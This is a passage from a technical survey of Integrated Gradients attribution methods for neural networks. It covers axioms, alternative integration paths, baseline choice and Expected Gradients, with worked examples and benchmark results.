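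Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative attributions whenever the output never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. With this axiom, averages of monotone path methods are again the only methods that meet all the requirements.

Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second step, the claim that the straight line is the only symmetric path. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in exactly those cases and curved in all others. Integrating gradients along this path satisfies the axiom but gives a different method from Integrated Gradients.

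Lerma and Lucas describe their curve as monotone, but it isn't always. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), for example, x₁ first decreases. Making the curve shallow enough for the endpoints fixes this, so the counterexample still holds. They call it artificial and would keep straight lines unless there is a good reason to use another path.

### Four repaired theorems

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove four theorems, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method, among those considered, that satisfies a particular set of axioms.

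| Compared with | Conditions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Other single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods, on analytic functions | A rule for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations |

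Affine scale invariance means that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, as long as the model, input and baseline are converted too. A path method with this property must use the same path, stretched to fit, for every pair of endpoints. Symmetry forces the features to move together along the diagonal from all zeros to all ones, and stretching that diagonal to fit other endpoints gives a straight line. This rules out the curve of Lerma and Lucas, whose shape depends on the endpoints. Shapley–Shubik also satisfies both conditions, and the first theorem excludes it only because it averages many paths.

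The other theorems do not assume a path, but they need stronger conditions. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), x₂ must therefore get three times as much as x₁. Integrated Gradients meets this condition, giving 16 and 48, but Shapley–Shubik does not, giving 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the condition looks more natural for investors who pool their money than for the inputs of a model.

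Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is at least as sensitive to one feature as to another everywhere between baseline and input, the first feature gets at least as much credit per unit of change. The same rule applies to features of two different models. In (x₁ + x₂)³ the two slopes are always equal, so the credit per unit must be equal. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement, giving both features 16 per unit, but Shapley–Shubik does not, giving x₁ 19 and x₂ 15. For ReLU networks, which have kinks, the theorem needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of symmetric monotonicity that uses small differences instead of derivatives.

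The last theorem starts from products of powers, such as (x₁ − x₁')¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x₂'). If both features lie 2 above the baseline, the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley–Shubik divides it equally, while Integrated Gradients divides it 100 to 1, in proportion to the exponents. For the same reason, x₁²x₂ gave 8 and 4. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so the method is completely determined if every term is divided by this rule and the attributions of ever longer Taylor approximations must converge to those of the function. ReLU networks are not analytic, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if the ReLUs are replaced by smooth functions that approximate them more and more closely, the attributions approach those of the original network, as long as the path does not run along a kink.

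None of these conditions determines the baseline. Every theorem assumes a given x' and determines only how to divide f(x) − f(x'). For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the only attribution that satisfies the axioms is (1/2, 1/2) when the baseline is (0, 0), and (0, 1) when the baseline is (1, 0). The advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero is practical and doesn't follow from any axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that any single method is best, since no cost-sharing method can satisfy every desirable property.

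### Why straight lines collect noise

The main reason to look for other paths is that Integrated Gradients often produces speckled maps on photographs, with large attributions far from the object. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces part of this noise to the straight-line path.

In one of their examples, the output hardly changes after the image has reached 30% of its brightness, yet the gradients remain large because the contributions of different pixels cancel. If two pixels brighten at the same rate and have slopes of 100 and −100, the output doesn't change, but one pixel gains credit and the other loses it. Each pixel's own contributions build up along the path instead of canceling, because gradients at different points of the line tend to resemble each other. Checking completeness can't reveal the problem, because the attributions still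 add up to the correct total.

Calling these attributions noise is partly a judgement about which parts of the image the network should use. The gradients are real properties of the network, even where a person sees only background.

### Guided IG: moving the least sensitive pixels first

Guided IG uses the network's gradients to determine the path. At each step, it selects the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, usually the lowest 10%, from those that have not yet reached their final value, and moves only these towards the input. The path ends when every pixel matches the input. To keep the path close to the straight line, the user can divide the line into segments and run the procedure on each one, so that the path returns to the line at the anchor points between segments.

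The method satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. *Guided Integrated Gradients* also proves that the method preserves symmetry, using the fact that two features with equal values at every point of the path get equal attributions. The method does not satisfy linearity, because changing the model changes the path. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), both slopes are always equal, so the features move together and each gets 1/2. If 2x₁ is added to the model, linearity requires attributions of 2.5 and 0.5. But x₂ now has the smaller slope and moves first, while x₁ is still 0, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 3.

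Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the maps with human annotations, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an Inception network on ImageNet, the straight line scored 0.655 and Guided IG scored 0.712. For a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the straight line scored 0.833. Guided IG scored 0.619 without anchor points, and between 0.850 and 0.865 with 10, 20 or 40 of them.

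Later tests give conflicting results on Guided IG's gain over Integrated Gradients. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares the methods on six newer networks. On all six, Guided IG's attributions overlapped less with the object than those of Integrated Gradients, and removing its top-ranked pixels lowered the network's confidence less. Guided IG is also slower, taking about 32 milliseconds per step against 1.6 for Integrated Gradients, because each point on its path depends on the one before, so the points can't be processed in parallel.

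### Blur IG and Spectral IG: from coarse to fine

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan introduced in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so large shapes appear before fine texture. The user doesn't have to pick a colour for the baseline, but still has to choose the strength of the blur, which determines the reference point.

Blur IG satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance, and it also satisfies linearity because its path does not depend on the model. But the path need not be monotone. As the image sharpens, a dark pixel inside a small bright ring on a dark background first brightens, because the ring's light concentrates around it, and then darkens again. Non-decreasing positivity can therefore fail. Symmetry can fail too, because two pixels with equal values at both ends of the path may have different neighbours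 and so change differently in between.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, compared ten existing methods on six ImageNet networks, using tests that reveal or blur out pixels in order of attribution. Blur IG did best, but they suggest that the tests may favour it because the tests blur the image in much the same way as its path does.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also go from coarse to fine, but without blurring. For each colour channel, they treat the difference between photograph and baseline as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a singular value that measures its strength. Strong patterns usually correspond to large shapes and weak ones to texture and noise.

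The path adds the strong patterns first. By default, the strongest pattern grows during the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong grows between 30% and 70%, and the weakest ones grow during the last 40%. An overlap parameter controls this schedule. At its maximum, all the patterns grow together and the path is a straight line. For any given number of patterns, the strongest ones approximate the full difference as closely as possible. Kim and colleagues stress that this result applies to the images on the path and does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

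Each method's score was how much more confident the network was when it was given the top-ranked pixels than when it was given the image without them. Spectral IG had the best score in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, and took only about 16% longer than Integrated Gradients. In a small test on text, it came close to Integrated Gradients only when the overlap was large, so its advantage seems to depend on the structure of natural images.

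Kim and colleagues state that the method preserves all the axiomatic guarantees of Integrated Gradients. It satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, but a small example shows that its path need not be monotone. Take a two-by-two image with three white pixels and one black pixel, and a black baseline. The strongest pattern spreads some light over the black pixel, which rises to about 0.41 of full brightness before it returns to 0. This pixel can therefore receive a nonzero attribution, although its value is the same in the baseline and the input. The white pixels also follow different paths, as the one diagonally opposite the black pixel overshoots to about 1.16 while the other two are still at about 0.74. Interchangeable pixels can thus get different attributions. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry, for operations on the whole image such as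 mirroring it or turning it by 90 degrees.

### FRInGe: starting from an undecided prediction

Martino and Tschiatschek define the reference point as a prediction that gives every class the same probability, instead of as an image. They follow the shortest path between the actual prediction and this reference in Fisher–Rao geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions. Taking the square roots of the probabilities places every prediction on a sphere, where this path is an arc of a great circle. For two classes, the halfway point between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.85, 0.15), whereas ordinary averaging gives (0.75, 0.25).

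The method then changes the photograph step by step, producing a series of images for which the network's predictions roughly follow the route. Limits on the size of each step and a preference for smooth changes keep the images from becoming erratic. The attribution is the integral of the gradient along the resulting path of images, with the sign reversed because the path starts at the input.

The user no longer has to choose a baseline image, but completeness becomes weaker. The attributions add up to the change in output between the photograph and the last image the search reached, and the network may not be fully undecided about that image. A tighter limit on the steps usually makes the integral more accurate but leaves the final prediction further from the reference. The method also loses linearity, since the path depends on the model, and the attribution for one class depends on the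 outputs for all the others.

FRInGe did best on a test of whether the size of the attributions matches changes in confidence. When pixels were added, its average score was higher than those of all ten existing methods on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, against 0.577 for Blur IG and 0.443 for Integrated Gradients. Versions without the preference for smooth changes did worse, so the Fisher–Rao geometry alone doesn't explain the result.

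### IDGI and entropy-regularized IG: dividing each step differently

Two further methods can keep the straight line but divide each step's change in output differently among the features. Suppose that two features with slopes of 3 and −1 each move by 0.1 in one step, so the output rises by 0.2. Integrated Gradients multiplies each slope by the movement, which gives 0.3 and −0.1. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) divides the 0.2 in proportion to the squared slopes, 9 to 1, which gives 0.18 and 0.02. Entropy-regularized IG divides the squared slopes by a temperature τ, then applies a softmax to set the proportions. With the recommended τ = 3, the shares are about 0.187 and 0.013. A higher temperature makes them more equal.

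The shares in each step add up to the change in output, so both methods satisfy completeness with any number of steps, and the completeness check can't detect too few steps. Neither method satisfies linearity, because both square the slopes, or affine scale invariance, because a change of units changes the slopes. When the output rises, every share is positive or zero, even for a feature that pulls the output down, as the second feature does in the example. Both methods also do not account for how far each feature moves. If f = x₁ + x₂ and only x₁ changes, both assign half of the credit to x₂.

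Entropy-regularized IG also violates the dummy axiom, because a softmax never assigns a share of exactly zero. If f = x₁, then x₂ has no effect on the output but still gets 42% of the credit at τ = 3.

In return, the maps become far more stable. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* measures how much they change under small random disturbances of the photograph. For a ResNet-101, the largest change was 0.69 with Integrated Gradients, 0.01 with IDGI and 0.00009 with entropy-regularized IG. Part of this difference comes from the scale of the maps, and after correcting for scale the values are 30, 19 and 1.1. The entropy-regularized maps also overlapped better with the object, at 0.16 against 0.08 for Integrated Gradients and 0.02 for IDGI.

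The ranking of the pixels improved much less. In a test that revealed pixels in order of attribution, entropy-regularized IG scored 0.489 and IDGI 0.492, both ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.395. According to the paper, stability alone does not make an explanation faithful. A map that gave every pixel the same share would explain nothing, yet it would hardly change under such disturbances.

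## How the baseline changes the attribution

The baseline x', which none of the axioms determines, enters the Integrated Gradients formula in two places. It sets the distance xᵢ − xᵢ' that multiplies each feature's average slope. It also sets where the straight-line path starts, and so which slopes are averaged. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula the same way, into "Delta" and "cumulated gradients". A feature's distance depends only on its own baseline value, but its average slope can depend on every feature's baseline value.

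### Four baselines for one prediction

The function f = x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 12, shows the two effects separately. The pairs in the table give the values for x₁ and x₂.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Distances | Average slopes | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2, 3 | 4, 4/3 | 8, 4 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 2, 0 | 6, 4/3 | 12, 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0, 3 | 6, 4 | 0, 12 |
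| (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 2 | 19/3, 7/3 | 19/3, 14/3 |

When the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (0, 3), the average slope for x₂ stays at 4/3, because that slope is x₁² and x₁ takes the same values on both lines. The distance for x₂ falls from 3 to 0, so its attribution falls from 4 to 0. For x₁, the distance stays at 2, but the average slope rises from 4 to 6 because x₂ is 3 along the whole line instead of growing from 0. The attribution of x₁ therefore rises from 8 to 12.

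The first three baselines in the table all meet the near-zero criterion of Sundararajan and colleagues exactly, yet they give different attributions. Infinitely many other baselines also meet it, because the output is 0 whenever either feature is 0. A baseline of (0, b) gives 8 + 4b/3 to x₁ and 4 − 4b/3 to x₂, so the attributions move from (8, 4) to (12, 0) as b goes from 0 to 3. Baselines of the form (a, 0), with a between 0 and 2, cover the rest of the range, down to (0, 12). Every split of the 12 units into two nonnegative shares therefore comes from some baseline with an output of 0. Baselines outside these ranges of a and b can also give negative attributions. For example, with the baseline (0, 6), x₂ falls from 6 to 3 on the way to the input and receives −4.

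Choosing a baseline where the model's output is near zero fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. With the baseline (1, 1), the sum is 12 − 1 = 11, so the attributions explain only the part of the output above 1.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the near-zero criterion. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and outputs a class score and bounding box coordinates for each. It still outputs boxes and class scores when given a black image, so a black baseline does not have an output of zero. They suspect that the criterion looked workable in 2017 because the original applications were mostly classifiers with a softmax, which pushes the scores of most classes close to zero. In their view, the user should choose the baseline from the inputs alone and then read the attribution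 as an explanation of f(x) − f(x'), whatever the value of f(x').

This reading is sound because completeness holds for any baseline, but it doesn't help much with choosing one. Cui and Fan allow any image as a baseline but prefer black because, they argue, both people and models understand a pixel by how far it is from zero. For models, whether black is zero depends on the preprocessing. Many image networks subtract the average colour of the training photographs before the first layer, so zero represents a medium shade and black is a negative number.

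### Missingness

The other criterion of Sundararajan and colleagues, a complete absence of signal, depends on what it means for a feature to be absent, which researchers call missingness. In cooperative game theory, where the formula comes from, a participant either belongs to a group or does not. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, published in Distill, that a machine-learning model usually can't leave a feature out, because it needs a number for every feature, and the number used for an absent feature may itself mean something.

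Their example is a model that predicts a patient's risk from health data, including blood sugar. The model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Zero is therefore one of the most alarming values the feature can have, which makes it a poor way to represent a missing measurement. If a patient really had a blood sugar of zero, which would be fatal, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no credit for the high risk, because the feature's value minus its baseline is zero.

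Features close to average also receive little attribution when the baseline is an average value, even though that choice seems more neutral. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the mean state as the baseline for Lorenz-63, a simple three-variable model of a moving fluid whose states circle around two lobes. All three variables received little attribution around the centre, between the lobes. This is probably due in large part to the small distance from the mean state, so the low attribution does not show that the variables are unimportant there.

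What counts as an empty input is even less obvious in genomics, where the input is a string of DNA letters. According to the review *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), the choice of baseline can strongly affect the accuracy of the attributions, and there is no accepted guideline for choosing one.

### Blindness to the baseline colour

With a black baseline, a black pixel has the same value as the baseline and gets no credit, even if it is part of the object. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a photograph of a killer whale. The image classifier Inception V4 recognises the whale with high confidence, but the attribution map leaves out the black parts of its body. In another of their figures, the reader can pick any colour as the baseline, and pixels of that colour disappear from the map.

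With a black baseline, a pixel's credit grows in proportion to its brightness. If two pixels have the same average slope, one at 95% of full brightness gets 19 times as much credit as one at 5%. A baseline of random noise doesn't solve the problem either, because some of the photograph's pixels will happen to be close to the noise and will lose credit for no good reason.

A zero attribution is easy to misread. For example, let f = x₁(1 − x₂), which responds to contrast between two neighbouring pixels. Its output is largest, at 1, for the input (1, 0), where x₁ is white and x₂ is black. Changing either pixel to the other's colour would reduce the output to 0.

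| Baseline | Amount to share out | White pixel x₁ | Black pixel x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| White, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey, (1/2, 1/2) | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The network's output depends on both pixels, but the black baseline assigns attribution only to the white pixel, and the white baseline only to the black one. A grey baseline treats the two equally here, but it would assign no attribution to any pixel of the same grey.

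It is debatable whether this is a flaw. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline is partly meant to give baseline values zero credit, since nobody wants a method to highlight missing features. The map of the whale correctly shows how the photograph differs from a black image, but it is misleading when read as a map of the pixels the network uses, which is how most people read such maps.

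In medicine, the same property can be an advantage. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers an ideal baseline that shows the same patient without the disease. This baseline matches the real scan in all the healthy tissue, so Integrated Gradients can give credit only to the diseased part. The paper also shows that the attribution error is at most proportional to the distance between the chosen baseline and this ideal one. An all-zero image usually differs from a scan in large healthy areas, which can then wrongly receive credit.

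An upper bound limits only the worst case, so a more distant baseline can still do better on a particular scan. Even the ideal baseline, a healthy version of the same scan, can hide a network's mistake. Suppose the network has learned to recognise a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. The label would appear in both the real scan and the healthy version, so it would get no credit, just like the black skin of the whale. The attribution map would look medically sensible but wouldn't show that the network used the label.

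### Paths through unfamiliar inputs

The distances depend only on the two ends of the line, but the slopes are measured at the points in between. With an artificial baseline, many of these points are unlike anything in the training data, so training does little to constrain the network's behavior there.

Suppose that x₁ records whether a patient smokes, so that it is always 0 or 1, and consider two models:

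f = x₁ + x₂

g = x₁ + x₂ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The extra term in g is 0 whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so the two models make the same prediction for every possible patient. However, Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ also takes every value in between. It gives (1, 1) for f and (0, 2) for g. Both results add up to 2, so both satisfy completeness. Implementation invariance does not require the attributions to match, because f and g are different functions once those intermediate values are included.

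A language model receives embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and in ordinary use every embedding belongs to an actual token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no suitable baseline because they never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as an absence of information. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it can use its mask token, which stands for "no information at this position", as the baseline.

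The paper also describes every state on the path from the mask to the real token as one the model was trained on. That seems too strong. Masking swaps one embedding for another, while the path runs through mixtures of the two, so the model was trained on the baseline but not on most of the points along the path.

*TIMING* (2025) points out that when a zero baseline is used for a time series, every point on the path is a scaled-down copy of the original series. The network therefore never processes a version with one stretch missing and the rest intact, although users often want to know about that case.

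A dimmed photograph is still a picture, and often a recognisable one, but the attribution does not build up evenly along the line from the black baseline to the full image. In the example that Sturmfels and colleagues plot, most of it accumulates near the black end, where Swain and Singhi also found the fastest changes. Much of the attribution therefore comes from images far darker than a typical training photograph.

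A test on tabular data shows that unrealistic inputs are not always a disadvantage. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses a different kind of attribution, which replaces a feature's value with values from other cases. These can come from any case in the data, which may create impossible combinations, or only from similar cases, which mostly avoids them. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the two resulting rankings ranged from 0.47–0.58 for a dataset of Californian house prices to 0.80–0.82 for an insurance dataset. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, changed most.

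On artificial data with correlated features and a known answer, drawing values from any case gave results closer to that answer than drawing them from similar cases. The paper concludes that values from any case show how the model responds when a feature changes, while values from similar cases show the effects that occur within the data. By the same reasoning, a path through unusual inputs can still give us true information about the model, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves on real cases.

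### Measured sensitivity on photographs

Kim and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters for Integrated Gradients and for two methods that follow other paths, Guided IG and Spectral IG. They used a ResNet18 classifier and 500 ImageNet photographs, with three baselines: a black image, an image filled with the average colour, and a blurred copy of the photograph.

Their score, DiffID, is the result of an insertion test minus the result of a deletion test. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and averages the network's confidence in the class along the way. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph in the same order and averages the confidence again. A good ranking makes confidence rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so a higher DiffID is better. For example, on another network, VGG16, Integrated Gradients with a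 black baseline scored 0.309 on insertion and 0.069 on deletion, which gives a DiffID of 0.240. The results for ResNet18 were as follows.

| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Replacing the black baseline image with a blurred one nearly doubles the score of Integrated Gradients. The other two methods depend less on the baseline, and each of the three scores highest with a different one. So even for one network and one test, the best baseline depends on the path.

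The baseline also changes how the methods compare. With a black baseline, Spectral IG leads Integrated Gradients by 0.189, but with a blurred baseline it leads by only 0.010, and Guided IG falls behind Integrated Gradients. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path may therefore come from compensating for a poor baseline. This affects most published comparisons, because they use black. In the table above, the order of the methods changes from one column to the next, even though the methods within each column share a baseline. This counts against the argument in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that its own comparisons hold regardless of the baseline because all the methods share the same one.

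That paper tested its own method, entropy-regularized IG, with twelve baselines on two networks. Single-colour images gave results close to those of the default black baseline, while other kinds of baseline differed more. Entropy-regularized IG does not multiply by the distance from the baseline, so this result fits the idea that the distance is the main reason Integrated Gradients is so sensitive to colour. The evidence is only indirect, because the paper did not repeat the test with Integrated Gradients.

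DiffID also depends on a baseline, because its insertion and deletion tests both have to replace the missing pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests is highly sensitive to the choice of replacement. An attribution method may also score better when its baseline matches the replacement. When Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs, the blurred baseline did especially well if they removed the pixels by blurring them. The scores in the table show that the baseline has a large effect on the ranking of pixels, but they are weaker evidence that a blurred baseline gives a truer explanation than a black one.

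### Text, brain signals and a model of a fly's vision

The measured effect of the baseline is sometimes much smaller for data other than images. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, 2025) studied a language model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. They ran Integrated Gradients on about 4,700 tweets and sentences with four baselines, which replaced the word embeddings with zeros, the mask token, the padding token or the average embedding. Then they measured how much the score changed when they removed the top-ranked words and when they kept only those words.

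Three of the four baselines performed about equally, and the mask token was consistently worse by a small but statistically significant margin. This is surprising because the underlying model, RoBERTa, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask seems like a natural way to represent a missing word. The mask may do worse because only a small share of each text was masked in training, whereas the baseline masks every word.

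Both tests depend only on how the words rank by attribution, so they can't detect a change in the amounts attributed. Those amounts did change, because the model's output for the baseline varied with the type of baseline and the length of the text. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros mainly because they usually gave the lowest output.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, also found little sensitivity to the baseline. Their network detects depression from recordings of electrical brain activity, made with 19 electrodes on 140 people. They ranked the electrodes by attribution using two baselines, and Kendall's tau between the rankings was high in all five rounds of testing. One baseline was all zeros, but the paper describes the other as random noise in one place and as specific to each person in another. They also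 ignored the signs of the attributions and averaged over time and over people before ranking the electrodes, which could have hidden large differences between individual explanations.

*FlyHack* (2026) checks attributions against the actual effects of changing a network. It studies models of a fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections, and attributes two behaviours to individual connections instead of input features. The researchers can find a connection's true effect by replacing its signal and observing what happens.

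The clearest result is for a simpler method related to Integrated Gradients. The simpler method multiplies a single gradient by the difference between a connection's signal and its baseline. When the researchers replaced signals with their average values, attributions that used the same averages as the baseline had a mean rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects. With a baseline of zero, the correlation was 0.126. Among the most important connections, the correlation also fell, from 0.783 to 0.132.

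Matching the baseline to the intervention did not always make Integrated Gradients accurate. When the replacement signals came from a different visual input, the correlation between its attributions and the true effects was 0.638 for one behaviour and 0.118 for the other, compared with 0.813 and 0.762 for the single-gradient method. Both methods still ranked the important connections highly with every baseline, but according to *FlyHack*, the sizes of the attributions are meaningful only for the replacement that the baseline represents.

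## Ways of choosing a baseline

Researchers have proposed many baselines: fixed values, altered copies of the input, real cases, results of an optimisation, and averages over whole datasets. Integrated Gradients compares the prediction with something different for each baseline.

### Constant values

The simplest baseline gives every feature a fixed value. With zeros or a black image, the attribution explains how the output differs from the output for an empty input, provided that zero means empty. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) uses a black image for handwritten digits but not for prostate cancer patients, because it makes little sense to define a patient whose features contain no information. For them, the baseline is an imaginary patient with each feature's average value in the training data, so the attribution shows how a patient's differences from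 the average affect the prediction.

An average baseline can be as unrealistic as a zero baseline. The average ImageNet photograph is a uniform grey, and the average of a yes-or-no feature such as smoking is a value no patient has. If most of the data come from one class, the average also resembles that class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) rejects the average for pathology slides partly for this reason.

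"Black" and "zero" are also not always the same. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines black as the smallest value in the image. If a programmer adds 0.5 to every pixel and adjusts the network to compensate, the black baseline also rises by 0.5, so the attributions stay the same. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions change unless the programmer adds 0.5 to the baseline too.

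### Altered copies and noise

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes several baselines that avoid blindness to a single colour. One is the maximum-distance baseline, which sets each pixel to the farther end of its range, so 0.9 becomes 0 and 0.2 becomes 1. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph with the objects' outlines still visible, so it represents missing information poorly. Tan compared eleven baselines on three networks, and the maximum-distance baseline came last or tied for last on all three.

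A blurred copy of the image, used as the baseline, keeps the broad layout but removes detail, so the attribution shows what the detail adds. Blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so large, even areas get little attribution. The user also has to choose the blur strength. If the object is still recognisable in the blurred copy, the model's output may hardly differ between the two images, leaving little to attribute.

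A noise baseline also removes the layout. Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value from the full range. Gaussian noise can be centred on the photograph, and a parameter σ controls how much of the photograph remains. For brain recordings, Šarčević and Frid describe noise with the mean and variance of the training data. This noise keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its patterns over time, so comparing the recording with it shows the effect of those patterns more than the effect of a signal being present. A single noise baseline matches some features of the input by chance, so users normally average the attributions over several.

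### Real examples

A real input can also serve as the baseline. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) explain a network that infers physical activity from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signals. They argue that a baseline of zeros has no physiological meaning. They use a resting ECG instead, because cardiologists judge changes in an ECG against one taken at rest.

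Two recordings rarely begin at the same point in the heartbeat. If a peak in one coincides with a flat stretch in the other, xᵢ − xᵢ' is large for reasons unrelated to exertion. Getnet and colleagues therefore try every shift of the resting ECG within one heartbeat. They multiply the two signals sample by sample at each shift, add up the products, and keep the shift with the largest absolute sum. This aligns the starting points but not the heart rates, so a faster heartbeat can still drift out of alignment with the baseline over a longer segment.

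*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* explains networks that classify tissue slides from many small patches, each represented by an embedding. For a slide with a tumour, it takes the baseline patches from tumour-free slides. Patches drawn from all slides could include other tumours, which would hide the difference between tissue with and without a tumour.

The drawback of using a real example as the baseline is that it also differs from the input in accidental ways. A healthy slide from another laboratory may have a different stain, and if the network is sensitive to the stain, Integrated Gradients will assign some of the credit to that difference.

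### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual baseline reduces the accidental differences. It is made by changing the input as little as possible until the network predicts another class. The attribution then explains why the network predicted the original class rather than the other one. Martino and Tschiatschek describe one such method, IG², which constructs both the counterfactual and the path to it by repeatedly matching the network's internal representations.

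A small change to the input that changes the prediction may not make the input resemble the other class. Alterations too slight for a person to see are often enough to flip an image classifier's prediction. An attribution based on such a counterfactual reveals a weakness of the network but little about how the network normally distinguishes the two classes.

### A baseline with a neutral output

Tan argues that most baselines look uninformative to people, when what matters is whether they are uninformative for the model. The proposed measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

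H = −Σ p_c log p_c

which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Tan's baseline is the input with the highest entropy. A gradient search finds it once for each model, and it then serves for every prediction.

Tan tested the idea on small artificial datasets in which only certain features determined the label. Among baselines that gave every feature the same value, those close to the entropy maximum produced the most accurate attributions. The true attributions for handwritten digits are unknown, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods as the standard instead. The best baselines again tended to lie near the maximum, though less closely. A baseline of zero worked well for networks whose entropy peaked near zero.

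The maximum-entropy baseline had mixed results against other baselines. In a test that removed highly ranked pixels, it scored 0.321 on a simple network, against 0.274 for the best existing baseline. On a ResNet18, Gaussian noise scored slightly higher, 0.451 against 0.445. The test filled in the removed pixels with the maximum-entropy baseline, and *Back to the Baseline* proves that the choice of filler can change which method scores best, even for a linear model.

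A more basic difficulty is that many inputs can have the same maximum entropy. Suppose a model has two classes whose logits differ by x₁ + x₂. The classes are equally likely wherever x₁ + x₂ = 0, for example at (0, 0) and (5, −5). For the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the logit difference of 2 between x₁ and x₂ as (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), and as (−4, 6) with the baseline (5, −5). Both baselines are neutral, so the attributions can depend on where the search for a baseline began.

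Martino and Tschiatschek's method also starts from equal probabilities, but they point out that the user could choose a different target. For instance, a tie between two selected classes would focus the explanation on the choice between them.

### Expected Gradients: averaging over many baselines

Instead of a single baseline, the user can choose a distribution D of baselines, often the training data, and average the attributions over it. Erion and colleagues call this method Expected Gradients:

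EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ') · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x'))]

E is the average over random draws of the baseline x' from D and of α from 0 to 1. For any one baseline, averaging over α gives the ordinary Integrated Gradients attribution. Expected Gradients is therefore the mean of these attributions, weighted by how common each baseline is in D.

In practice, the computer estimates the average as follows.

1. Draw a baseline x' from D, such as a random training example.
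2. Draw a number α between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
3. Compute the gradient at x' + α(x − x').
4. Multiply it, feature by feature, by x − x'.
5. Repeat these steps k times and average the results.

Each draw uses one point on one line, so 500 draws require 500 gradients. Running Integrated Gradients with 50 steps from each of 500 baselines would require 25,000.

In the earlier example, f = x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), suppose D contains the baselines (0, 3) and (2, 0) with equal probability. Their separate attributions are (12, 0) and (0, 12), so Expected Gradients gives the average, (6, 6). If the first draw is (0, 3) with α = 0.25, it contributes (6, 0). If the second is (2, 0) with α = 0.5, it contributes (0, 12). The estimate after these two draws is (3, 6), compared with the exact value of (6, 6).

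Completeness now takes the form

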